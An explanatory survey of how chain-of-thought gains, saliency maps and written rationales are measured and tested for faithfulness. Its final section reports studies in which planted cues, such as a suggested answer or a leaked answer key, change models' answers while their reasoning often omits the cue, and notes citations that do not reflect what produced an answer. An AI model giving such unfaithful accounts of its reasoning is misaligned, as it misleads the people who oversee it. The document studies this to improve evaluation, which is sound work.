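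In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought improved performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average performance was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

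Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Chain of thought raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference on CommonsenseQA and two similar datasets. They tested 182 pairings of model and dataset in the commonsense, knowledge and "soft reasoning" categories, using a strict significance threshold to account for the number of tests. The gain was significant in 59 pairings, 26 of which were on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, or its harder successor MMLU Pro. As much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Chain of thought thus helped mostly on questions that involved calculation, and having a program do the calculation usually worked better still.

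These scores and the kind of model tested are now out of date. Sprague and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to reason, whereas developers now train models to do it.

### Measuring the gain on a model that reasons unprompted

A comparison needs a condition without a rationale, and current models make that hard to arrange. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They tested 29 open-weight models and told them not to show any working under any circumstances. The models still wrote long answers about a third of the time. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines the same habit in models that have an explicit switch for reasoning. (Sprague and colleagues had guarded against it by checking that direct answers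 appeared early in the output.)

Ariel and colleagues compared chain of thought with two baselines on 398 competition mathematics problems, using Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. In the first baseline, they asked for the answer alone. In the second, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, so it had no room to reason. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the first baseline and 16.0 over the second. The model wrote long answers to 79% of the problems even when asked for the answer alone, so the 2.7-point gain comes mostly from comparing chain of thought with answers that also included reasoning.

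The right baseline depends on the question. A user deciding whether to add "think step by step" needs the requested baseline, while someone asking whether written rationales raise accuracy needs the forced one, though beginning a model's reply can itself disturb the output, as happened with one model in the study. There may be no choice of baseline for the newest systems, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

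Once both conditions exist, each question should go through both, and the analysis should use the pairs. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with these invented results:

| | Correct with rationale | Wrong with rationale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without rationale | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Wrong without rationale | 85 | 215 | 300 |
| Total | 735 | 265 | 1,000 |

The rationale repaired b = 85 answers and spoiled c = 50. With n questions, the gain in accuracy is

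d = (b − c)/n = 35/1,000 = 3.5 points,

and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(135 − 1.2)/1,000 ≈ 1.16 points.

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 1.2 to 5.8 points. The 865 questions on which both conditions agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty. An analyst who had only the two totals, 70.0% and 73.5%, would have to treat them as independent samples, which gives an interval of −0.4 to 7.4 points that includes zero.

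McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the rationale made no difference, each of the 135 changed answers would be as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A split at least as uneven as 85 to 50 would occur about 3 times in 1,000.

The counts also matter because a net gain of 3.5 points could come from either 35 repairs and no spoiled answers or 235 repairs and 200 spoiled answers. In the second case, a method for deciding when to reason would be useful.

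Some changes in a model's answers are noise, because a model that samples its words may answer the same question differently on a second run. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer choices on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. For one small model, this turned 150 right answers wrong and 158 wrong answers right. Running the no-rationale condition twice shows how many answers change by chance. Models also tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, so the analyst should resample whole passages instead of single questions when estimating uncertainty.

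### Reasoning switched on and off, 2025 and 2026

Ku also compared two models with reasoning on and off. On the same 1,037 questions, reasoning corrected 38 of GPT-5's wrong answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. For Claude Opus 4, it corrected 33 and made 7 wrong. The formula above gives gains of 3.4 points for GPT-5 (95% interval 2.2 to 4.6) and 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4 (1.3 to 3.7). The table separates these results by type of question. It also includes results from *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), and from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) for a Qwen and a Gemma model that had to find a numbered record in a long text.

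| Questions | Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 72.7 | 85.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6 | 83.8 |
| Law test, logical reasoning | GPT-5 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| Law test, logical reasoning | Claude Opus 4 | 94.0 | 97.9 |
| Law test, reading comprehension | GPT-5 | 95.8 | 98.5 |
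| Law test, reading comprehension | Claude Opus 4 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Finding a numbered record | Qwen | 13.0 | 97.7 |
| Finding a numbered record | Gemma | 26.3 | 78.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning still improves accuracy most reliably in mathematics. Even Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models that Ariel and colleagues tested, scored 16 points higher on competition problems when it reasoned step by step than when it was forced to answer directly.

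Step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy little on **reading comprehension** questions. On 404 questions, it corrected 5 of Claude Opus 4's answers and spoiled 4. That is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 2, and a model already at 97.5% has little room to improve. Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of 0.7 points on HotpotQA across their open-weight models. The record-finding task also involves reading, but the gains there are very large because the difficulty lies in counting through a long list. "Reading" is therefore too broad a category to predict the benefit, and checking whether the questions require the model to keep track of something is useful.

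**Factual recall** is the area where newer results differ most from those of 2024. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B short factual questions from two datasets, with no source text. Reasoning improved all three models' results on both datasets, although most of the questions need a single fact and no deduction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly, compared with 5–15% of facts it had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems to help models retrieve stored facts. These models were trained differently from those of Sprague and colleagues, and the questions are not multiple choice. Either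 difference could explain the change in results.

Reasoning also causes models to answer some factual questions incorrectly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) calls this "thinking-induced hallucination". When a model is unsure of a fact, a longer rationale adds no evidence and may lead it to confuse one name with another.

Researchers in this area now rarely study commonsense questions such as the hamburger example. None of the newer comparisons above reports them separately, so the best evidence still comes from Sprague and colleagues, whose results suggest almost no gain from prompting. It is unclear whether models trained to reason do better on these questions. STaR's 12.5-point gain came from training a weak model and may not predict the gain for a model that already answers most of them correctly.

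Reasoning can also lower accuracy. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it on tasks about the letters in a string (*SyntaxBench*, 2026). ChatGPT was less accurate when researchers made it score the words of its input.

### Whether the content of the rationale causes the gain

A model that writes a rationale does more computation before it answers, and produces text in a format that its training favoured. Either could raise accuracy even if the sentences were worthless. To separate these explanations, an experimenter replaces the rationale and measures accuracy again:

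| Replacement | What it suggests if accuracy stays as high |
|---|---|
| Meaningless filler of the same length | Extra computation is enough |
| Several direct answers and a vote, for the same number of tokens | Spending more is enough, however the model spends it |
| The rationale for another question | The general form of a rationale is enough |
| The model's own rationale with a false or irrelevant step | The answer does not depend on that step |
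| The rationale after the answer | Writing it does not help, though seeing examples or training on them may |

Wei and colleagues ran two of these controls on GSM8K with LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 6.5% with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with chain of thought. It was 6.4% when the model wrote only dots before answering, and 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. For that model, the gain depended on writing out the reasoning before the answer.

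Ye and Durrett found that text-davinci-002 gained 14.9 points on the synthetic questions when it wrote rationales before answering, but also 9.1 points when it wrote them afterwards, too late to affect the answer. More than half of the gain may therefore have come from the rationales in the prompt's examples, which showed the model how to do the task.

Filler does help some newer models. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on single attempts rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. To check whether the reasoning mode itself was responsible, they also tried the sentence once, which did consistently worse than repeating it. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy improved up to about 2,000 tokens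 of filler and then declined, and no length matched real reasoning.

The effect of filler depends on its content, however. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler, which often raised accuracy above the level without reasoning but never to the level of a real chain of thought. When Qwen3.5-397B did multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colours reduced it to nearly zero. A bad result with one filler may therefore show only that the filler confused the model, so an experiment needs to test several. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) offers evidence that models work on the question during filler. In its experiments, moving the internal state that a model had built up over the filler from one question to another showed that this state was specific to the original question.

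Gekhman and colleagues tested what real reasoning adds beyond filler. They extracted the facts the model had recalled in its rationale, removed anything that repeated the question or stated which answer was correct, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning off. This short list recovered most of the gain from reasoning, measured by whether any of several attempts was correct. This is good evidence that the rationale's content matters. The experiment is also one of the few here that guard against label leakage, though only partly, because the answer's name could stay in the list if no sentence tied it to the question.

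False steps seem to reduce accuracy. In the same study, rationales with invented facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer. This alone does not prove that the inventions caused the errors, since a model that knows little about a topic will tend to get both the facts and the answer wrong. Training results from STaR also hint that bad reasoning does harm. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled rationales more randomly, more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and models trained on them did worse. A direct test would insert a false step, let the model continue and check whether its answer is correct. Researchers use the same manipulation to test faithfulness, but they measure whether the answer changes.

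Comparing answers with and without reasoning at equal token budgets requires care. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that asking a model for a longer rationale changes what it writes as well as how much, so this is a poor way to isolate the effect of length. A vote among several direct answers is easier to interpret. On GSM8K, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model used 2,455 tokens per question with reasoning and 261 without, so nine direct answers use about as many tokens as one reasoned answer. Sprague and colleagues consider this kind of comparison the fair one, so they did not count the 0.7-point average gain outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks as a success for chain of thought.

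## Computing saliency for an answer and testing it

A saliency map doesn't change the model's answer, so accuracy can't measure the map's quality. The first test is whether its scores are faithful. If a map gives "friends" the highest score, changing "friends" should affect the model's confidence in *have fun* more than changing "with" does. Gradient methods estimate such effects from inside the network by calculating how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and run the model again.

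### Gradient methods

Write F(x) for the number to explain, here the probability of *have fun*. A network converts each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding xᵢ. The gradient gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ gives the rate at which F changes as each of those numbers changes. To get one score per token, the method can take the length of this vector or multiply it by the embedding:

aᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖  (gradient norm)

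aᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ  (gradient times input)

A gradient norm cannot be negative, so it shows how sensitive the answer is to a token but not whether the token counts for or against that answer. Gradient times input can indicate this because it can be positive or negative.

Both scores can miss a word that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, but f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and x gets no credit. Similarly, when a model is nearly certain of its answer, a tiny change to any word can barely move the probability, even where removing the word would move it a lot.

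Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, which stands for an input with no information, to the real input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 in the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the whole change in f. The scores always add up in this way:

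Σᵢ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise adding points if it is further off. For text, they use all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

### Perturbation methods

Occlusion, also called erasure or leave-one-out, hides one word at a time and records the fall in F:

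aᵢ = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Suppose the model gives *have fun* a probability of 0.80 for the full hamburger question. The invented numbers below produce the scores in the earlier saliency map for this question.

| Hidden word | Probability of *have fun* | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| friends | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| hamburger | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| eating | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| with | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| trying | 0.74 | 0.06 |
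| any other single word | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Words can interact, and occlusion does not account for this. Suppose that hiding both "friends" and "hamburger" lowers the probability by 0.50, to 0.30, although their separate scores add up to 0.60. The totals differ because an effect of 0.10 depends on having both words, and occlusion counts it in both words' scores.

SHAP divides such shared effects between the words. Its scores are Shapley values, a way of splitting a joint payoff that comes from game theory. Imagine revealing the words one at a time. A word's score is the average change in F when it appears, over every possible order:

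aᵢ = Σ_A [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ]

Here n is the number of words, A runs over every set of words that excludes i, and F(A) is the output when only those words are visible. To keep the arithmetic short, this example scores only two words and treats the rest of the hamburger question as fixed. Revealing "friends" adds 0.41 if "hamburger" is already visible and 0.61 − 0.30 = 0.31 if it is not, so its score is the average, 0.36. The same calculation gives "hamburger" 0.14, so the two scores now add up to 0.50.

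LIME estimates scores by regression. It hides many random combinations of words, records F each time and finds the weights w that best predict the results:

w = argmin Σⱼ π(zⱼ) (w · zⱼ − F(xⱼ))² + λR(w)

The vector zⱼ has a 1 for each visible word and a 0 for each hidden word in the altered question xⱼ. The function π sets how much each altered question counts, and the term λR(w) keeps the weights simple. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression but chooses π so that the weights approximate Shapley values. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that LIME's weights need not add up to the model's output, and that it is unclear which baseline SHAP should substitute for a hidden word.

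| Method | What it needs | Cost for n words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | The model's weights | One run and one gradient calculation |
| Integrated gradients | The model's weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Occlusion | The output | n + 1 runs |
| LIME | The output | Thousands of runs by default |
| SHAP, exact | The output | 2ⁿ runs |

The hamburger question has 12 words, so occlusion takes 13 runs and exact SHAP takes 4,096. For a passage of a few hundred words, only approximations of SHAP are practical. Gradient methods take little compute at any length, but most commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, so only their developers can use gradient methods on them.

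### When the answer is generated text

A multiple-choice model gives each answer one probability. A model that writes "They want to have fun" gives a probability to every token, and the user must decide what F should be. Explaining only "fun" is risky, because the model has already written "have" by then and may need little else. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log-probability over the whole answer. For an answer y of ℓ tokens,

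F(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

The input x is altered, but the answer stays fixed at what the model originally wrote. A contrastive score subtracts F for an alternative answer, such as *tasty*, from F for the actual answer, which removes credit from words that make both answers more likely.

When a model uses chain of thought, its final answer depends on the reasoning text as well as the question. If someone hides "friends" in the question but leaves the old reasoning in place, the answer may not change, because the reasoning still mentions friends. Having the model generate new reasoning measures the word's full effect, but takes more compute and adds random variation.

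When a model returns only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the similarity between its new answer and the original as F. Of the several similarity measures they tried, BERTScore, which compares texts using BERT's vectors, came closest on a summarisation task to reproducing the maps based on log-probabilities. They recommend log-probabilities where available. A similarity measure could also miss a small change that matters, such as "in 1912" becoming "in 1921".

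Token scores also need to be combined into scores for words and sentences. If a model splits "hamburger" into "ham" and "burger", adding the scores of the two pieces gives a score for the word. For sentences, adding favours long ones, averaging favours short ones, and positive and negative scores can cancel out. Perturbation methods can avoid this by hiding the whole sentence at once, which gives a different result from adding the scores of its parts, as the 0.50 and 0.60 above show.

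MExGen, the tool that Monteiro Paes and colleagues built, uses this to explain answers about long passages:

1. Split the passage into sentences, leaving the question out of the scoring if desired.
2. Hide sentences and score each one.
3. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, keep the others whole, and score everything again.

For a passage of eight 20-word sentences, scoring every word by occlusion takes 160 altered inputs, while scoring the sentences first and then splitting one of them takes 8 + 27 = 35. MExGen can also use versions of SHAP and LIME in which the number of altered inputs grows in proportion to the number of units. Its SHAP version combines each unit only with its neighbours. Its LIME version, C-LIME, hides only a few units at a time and can work with about ten altered inputs per unit.

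The first pass can miss repeated evidence. If two sentences state the same fact, hiding only one changes nothing, so occlusion scores both near zero. Still, sentences may be the best unit for many readers. Hong and Roth used MExGen for their saliency explanations, and their predictor improved far more with whole sentences than with single words.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and flip rate

The usual tests of faithfulness turn the map into a highlight and then remove text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, defined two measures that later papers widely adopted. For a highlight r,

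comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without r)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(r alone)

F is the probability of the answer the model originally gave, whether or not it was correct. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words should lower F a lot, and a sufficiency near zero, because keeping only those words should leave F about the same. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower value means the highlight is more sufficient.

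The two highest-scoring words in the hamburger question are "friends" and "hamburger". The invented probabilities below compare them with two arbitrary words.

| Input | *have fun* | *tasty* | *indigestion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without "friends" and "hamburger" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Only "friends" and "hamburger" | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Without "are" and "do" | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
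| Only "are" and "do" | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. The answer flips to *tasty* when the two words are removed. For "are" and "do" together, comprehensiveness is 0.03, sufficiency is 0.44, and the answer doesn't flip. The flip rate is the share of test questions whose answer flips when the chosen words are removed. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on the model's confidence. An answer with a confidence of 0.40 may flip after almost any edit, while one at 0.99 may stay the same even when the most important word is removed.

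The results also depend on how many words the highlight contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over highlights made of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. They report these averages for a BERT-based model that answered 48.7% of CoS-E questions correctly:

| Scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
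| Attention | 0.080 | 0.217 | 0.606 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.226 | 0.585 |
| LIME | 0.223 | 0.143 | 0.544 |
| Random numbers | 0.072 | 0.224 | 0.594 |

LIME did best on both faithfulness measures but worst on agreement with people, where it scored below random. Someone who picked a method by how sensible its maps looked would have rejected it. The gradient method was no better than random on sufficiency.

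However, LIME leads partly because it chooses its weights to predict what happens when words are removed, which is also what the test measures. In the extreme case, a program could try removing every pair of words and highlight the pair whose removal lowers the answer's probability most, and no other pair could score higher on comprehensiveness. Such a score is useful to someone who wants to know the effect of removing words, but it is weak support for a broader claim about how the model reasons.

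Monteiro Paes and colleagues observed a similar bias in how they measured the output, with MExGen's scores generally doing best when the test used the same measure as the explanation, such as log-probability or BERTScore. They also ran a removal test on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short Wikipedia passages, and scored each method by the area under the curve as they removed up to 20% of tokens. C-LIME scored 61.2, MExGen's SHAP version and plain occlusion 59.9, and PartitionSHAP, an existing SHAP tool, 59.4. These gaps are small, so occlusion, the simplest method, is a reasonable first choice for question answering.

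### Removing words leaves unnatural inputs

Deleting the top two words leaves "While eating a with, what are people trying to do?" If the model becomes less confident, the cause could be the missing information or the broken sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for images in 2017. They couldn't find an experiment that separated the effects of strange inputs from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they judged methods by mathematical properties instead.

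In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how serious the problem is. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google language model, one fine-tuned for a classification task and one that follows general instructions. They edited the top-ranked 10 to 50% of tokens in sentences from film reviews, and counted an edited sentence as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

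| Edit to the top-ranked tokens | Unnatural for fine-tuned Gemma (%) | Unnatural for instruction-following Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Replace them with an "unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Replace them with a mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Have another language model fill the gaps | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

Fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to odd wording, so its own probabilities are a poor way to detect unnatural text. The edited sentences may therefore read unnaturally despite the low figures for the fine-tuned model. For the instruction-following model, which is closer to what most people use, replacing words with an "unknown word" or mask token nearly always produces unnatural text. Deleting them does so in about 20 to 81% of cases, depending on the attribution method. The choice of edit also affected which attribution method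 ranked best. On this model, the rankings agreed well with one another only when a language model filled the gaps.

A gentler fix is to randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero instead of removing whole tokens (Zhao and Aletras, 2023, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*). For comprehensiveness, a token with a higher saliency score loses more of its numbers, and for sufficiency it keeps more. Zhao and Aletras tested the measures by calculating how often each one rated a real attribution above a random one. The softer version raised this rate from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The softer version of sufficiency did not help on MultiRC, the only question-answering dataset of the four they used.

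These figures are low, since a coin toss would score 0.5 if no two attributions tied. Ties lower a measure's score, and they are more common because both measures count any rise in confidence as no change. Even so, a difference in comprehensiveness on a single question is very weak evidence that one map is more faithful than another. Averages over many questions, reported next to a random baseline, are much safer evidence.

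### How much the methods disagree

An answer has no single saliency map, because two correctly computed maps can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path. Shapley values give each variable half, because neither can raise F without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective, so disagreement between maps doesn't prove that one of them is wrong.

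An early test on language models, *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021), found a more worrying kind of disagreement. It compared gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Given the text "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the three methods produced different maps for the same predicted next word, "are". Ding and Koehn then made changes that should leave a faithful map much the same. They swapped nouns for equivalent ones, such as "nun" for "woman", and replaced the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. They measured the correlation between the saliency scores before and after each change, where 1 means perfect agreement.

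On a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, SmoothGrad's average correlations were 0.60 to 0.78 after noun swaps and 0.57 to 0.69 between the large and small models. The corresponding ranges for integrated gradients were 0.48 to 0.54 and 0.22 to 0.45. But on another type of network, the QRNN, SmoothGrad's correlation between models was only 0.01 to 0.14, so a method's good results on one architecture may not hold on another. The comparison between models is also debatable, since the smaller Transformer had 4 layers instead of 16 and may have reached the same predictions differently.

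In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's main experiment, an attribution method ranks the tokens, and a second language model, the editor, rewrites the top 10% to push the classifier towards a different label. For a positive film review, it might replace "clear" with "muddled". If the label doesn't change, the editor rewrites the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. This procedure avoids both broken sentences and imitation models. A more faithful ranking should need fewer changes to change the label. The table gives the average share of tokens masked for rewriting with one of their three editors, on 200 examples per dataset, and lower is better.

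| Ranking from | Fine-tuned, film reviews (%) | Fine-tuned, news topics (%) | Instruction-following, film reviews (%) | Instruction-following, news topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
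| Random order | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

The simple methods clearly beat random order on film reviews with the fine-tuned model. With the instruction-following model, the best of them saved only 4 points, and on news topics no method consistently beat random order. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used 5 points along the path, far below the 20 to 300 that its inventors recommend. The gradient norm did well, but this result is hard to generalise because Ding and Koehn had dropped the method after it did much worse than gradient times input in a preliminary study.

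These were all classification tasks, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave question answering to future work. For now, anyone relying on saliency for a general-purpose model should first check that the method beats random scores on that model and on similar questions.

### Training a model to handle missing words

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that these failures come from the models more than from the attribution methods. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but people want to know the effect of removing or replacing a word. The gradient predicts this effect only if the model is close to linear over such a large change, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that. Perturbation methods make large changes, but they test the model on inputs unlike its training data, so the results may show only how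 it handles nonsense.

They turn this into two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the measured effect of an edit to within a tolerance ξ:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δ is the actual change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply. In the hamburger example, occlusion is exactly right about hiding "friends", because it measured that. For hiding "friends" and "hamburger" together, adding the scores predicts a fall of 0.60 when the true fall is 0.50, an error of 0.10. The other condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the edited input.

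Madsen and colleagues address this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a program replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. The mask comes to mean "no information here", so a question with "friends" masked is an ordinary input for the model. To explain an answer, they compute integrated gradients using the mask's embedding as the baseline instead of zeros. Steerling-8B scores within roughly 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

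This makes the baseline a valid input, but the points along the path are less clearly valid. They blend the embeddings of the mask and the real token, whereas in training each position holds one or the other. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on. Integrated gradients scores add up to the total change in the model's output from a fully masked input, but a single word's score need not equal the effect of masking that word. The paper's four interpretability measures don't test this, because they all concern the human-readable concepts inside the model.

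It would be simple to test integrated gradients directly on Steerling-8B by masking one word at a time and comparing the fall in the answer's probability with that word's score. Where the two differ, the masking result is the better guide to what the word contributes, because it uses only the kind of input the model was trained on. Users of other open models could get some of this benefit by fine-tuning them on randomly masked inputs, although Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees than from training that way throughout.

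## Testing whether a written rationale is faithful

Removal tests work for highlights because every highlighted word is in the input, so an experimenter can delete the highlighted words or keep only those words. Much of a written rationale is not in the input. Deleting "hamburger" and "friends" from the question would test whether those words matter to the answer, but not whether the model relied on the idea that eating with friends "indicates a good time", because that idea is not in the question to be deleted. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason tests for saliency maps do not transfer directly to free text.

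Atanasova and colleagues built a rough equivalent of the sufficiency test for two datasets. If a rationale contains the model's reasons, an input made only from those reasons should produce the same prediction. On e-SNLI, many rationales follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so X can become the premise and Y the hypothesis. In one case, a model labelled a pair neutral and wrote "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the same model predicted entailment, so the stated reason did not produce the neutral label. On e-SNLI, 8 to 10% of the rationales failed the test, compared with 23 to 40% on ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense. Atanasova and colleagues could not construct such inputs for CoS-E, so the test cannot be used for questions like the hamburger example.

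Citations of retrieved documents are a kind of explanation, and they are easier to test because an experimenter can remove or alter the cited document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped to cause it. A model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. A reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong, although the document played no part in the answer. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations had this fault.

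For ordinary rationales, researchers change the question or the rationale and check whether the model's answers fit its explanation.

### Planting a cue

The best-known test works like this:

1. Ask the question and record the answer, say *have fun*.
2. Add a cue that favours another answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is *indigestion*", and ask again.
3. Keep only the questions where the answer switched to the one in the cue.
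4. Check whether the rationale gives the cue as a reason.

A rationale that fails the test left out something that changed the answer. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the rationale reported this cue, and the model may still leave out other influences.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's rationale mentions a cue that influenced its answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes two of the cues, an answer suggested by the user and a set of example questions whose correct answer was always (A). Models switched to the cued answer and gave other reasons for it. Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had influenced it 25% of the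 time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers. Among these, the rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

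The rates also depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young used two. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "professor said", and three other language models judged the cases where it found none.

| Cue | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three judges (%) |
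|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor cue has the highest rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as independent reasoning. The phrase search counts that as a pass, but a stricter judge may not.

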